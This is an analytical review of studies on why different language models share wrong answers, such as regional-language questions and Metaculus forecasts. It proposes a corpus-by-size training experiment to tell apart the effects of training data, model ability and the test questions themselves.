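*ADAGE* (2026) found that models also need some command of a language before they favor plausible wrong answers. On its Arabic questions, 34% of the errors were options designed to be nearly right, and 27% were unrelated options. In Amharic, the models scored near chance and their errors were spread almost evenly among the wrong options. Shared errors could therefore become more common as models improve in a regional language, even if the amount of training text they share stays the same.

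A larger model might avoid many of the 172 errors. Fukui suggests otherwise because the most accurate models make them too, but the 172 are by definition the items that even the best of these four models got wrong. DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the four as far as anyone knows, got 61% on religion, while the others got 45 to 50%. With only four models, three of them of undisclosed size, the study can't show how size affects accuracy.

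### Three models that forecast alike

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) raises the same issue. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of each of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, but the prompts didn't reveal them. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

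The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.74 and 0.75 for the other two pairs. Some outcomes may have been in the training data, but leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the average. Spiro lists three possible causes (overlapping training text, similar tuning on human feedback and similar architecture) but doesn't try to separate them.

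These correlations look high mainly because every error includes the same outcome. If an event happened, any forecast below 100% is too low, and if it didn't, any forecast above 0% is too high. Suppose two people pick random numbers between 0 and 1 and half of the events happen. The variance of the outcomes is 1/4 and the variance of each person's forecasts is 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is:

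(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

That is about as high as the correlations between the models, although the two people share nothing. Comparing the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative.

Spiro also offers more direct evidence that the models learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of events in much the same subject areas as the models do, especially technology. The correlation was 0.87, but across only five subject areas. People and models might also share a bias because events in some areas turned out in ways nobody could have foreseen.

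### Two corpora and two sizes

An experiment could separate these causes. Researchers would train small and large models on two corpora that have no documents in common. They would use the same architecture and number of tokens throughout, and no post-training. Each combination would need at least two runs with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters and the order of the text. The researchers would then give all the models the same questions and measure error agreement for each kind of pair. These are the results that each explanation predicts:

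| Pair of models | Training text | Size or ability | The questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus, different size | high | low | high |
| Same size, different corpus | low | high | high |
| Different corpus and size | low | low | high |
| Same corpus and size, different seed | high | high | high |

If models share errors mainly with others trained on the same corpus, the training text is the main cause. If they share errors mainly with models of the same size, the main cause is probably ability. If every pair of models agrees about equally often, the cause is the questions or the answer key. All three may contribute, and the gaps between the rows would then show how much each matters. If one corpus produced more accurate models, researchers would also have to compare models with similar scores.

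Researchers could test the effect of training text more directly by adding a false statement to one corpus, such as a wrong description of an obscure script. They could then check whether both sizes of model repeat it, and whether models trained on the other corpus make the same mistake anyway.

The runs with different seeds matter because even closely related models don't make all the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. Two graders built from the same base model, differing only in the seed used for further training, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models.

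Size alone can also make models more alike. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared the next-token predictions of models trained on the same text with different random seeds. With ten times the parameters, disagreement fell by roughly a third. However, the models' shared error fell even faster, so larger models seem to share a smaller part of their remaining error. That result depends on an estimate of the lowest possible loss.

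The models would also have to start training from scratch. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let some models share the early part of their training and then continue separately. The longer the shared part, the less the models disagreed. Sharing the first half would remove about 63% of the disagreement between models trained separately on the same corpus, according to the trend they fitted. Inherited parameters can therefore make models more alike, apart from any effect of the text.

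### The closest existing experiments

No published study appears to have run this test on wrong answers. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) describes a similar test, which trained models of 40M to 760M parameters on ten different selections of text and measured their loss on six test sets. Changing the training text generally helped or hurt small and large models alike, often even on individual test items. The effects on the smallest and largest models matched less well on two question-answering sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, so the result may be less reliable for local facts. The study compared losses, so it doesn't show whether the models chose the same wrong answers.

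Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied the architecture as well. These are average losses on five tests for two models of almost the same size, each trained on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training text | Llama (417M) | Mamba (421M) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 4.04 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 4.68 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 4.78 | 4.75 |

The choice of corpus made a much larger difference than the choice of architecture, even though Llama is a transformer and Mamba isn't. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also report that model size has almost no effect on the relationship between loss on ordinary text and loss on the tests, though larger models still had lower losses. Two models with the same loss can fail on different questions, and the researchers leave open whether their models behave alike.

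Other comparisons point the same way. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* compared models with three different architectures trained on the same text. The probabilities they gave to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, though any competent models of English would agree to some extent because they all learn which words are common. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared which words models pay attention to. Models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data, were more alike (0.89) than models from different labs with the same architecture (0.79).

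In a small study, *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) tested whether classifiers give matching answers because they share a pretrained model, learned from the same labeled examples or have similar parameter counts. On a scale where 50% means no effect, sharing a pretrained model reached at most 54%, and similar size had about the same effect or a slightly stronger one. Neither explains much, and the study counted matching correct answers as well as matching errors.

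The evidence that shared data can cause shared errors is clearer outside language models. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that image models' errors became less alike as their training methods diverged, and were least alike when the models were trained on different datasets. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested systems that make decisions about people and found that sharing training data reliably made their outcomes more alike. But Fukui has to infer shared data from shared errors, and these experiments don't rule out other causes of shared errors.

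Researchers could already run a version of the deciding experiment without training anything, by comparing the wrong answers of existing models. *DataDecide* (2025) provides models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, for each of 25 corpora. But researchers would learn little about regional knowledge from the comparison, because the corpora include general web collections that partly overlap, and the smallest models may score too close to chance to be useful.

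Errors can also be traced to training documents. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the training data of the open OLMo models for passages matching a model's answer word for word. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used it to look for the sources of one model's moral judgments in six languages, but not to explain errors that several models share.

A match would show that the model had the false claim in its training data, not that the claim caused the error. To show causation, researchers would have to remove the passage and retrain the model. The tool would also miss an error like the one about Wancho if the models guessed it from true statements about other scripts.
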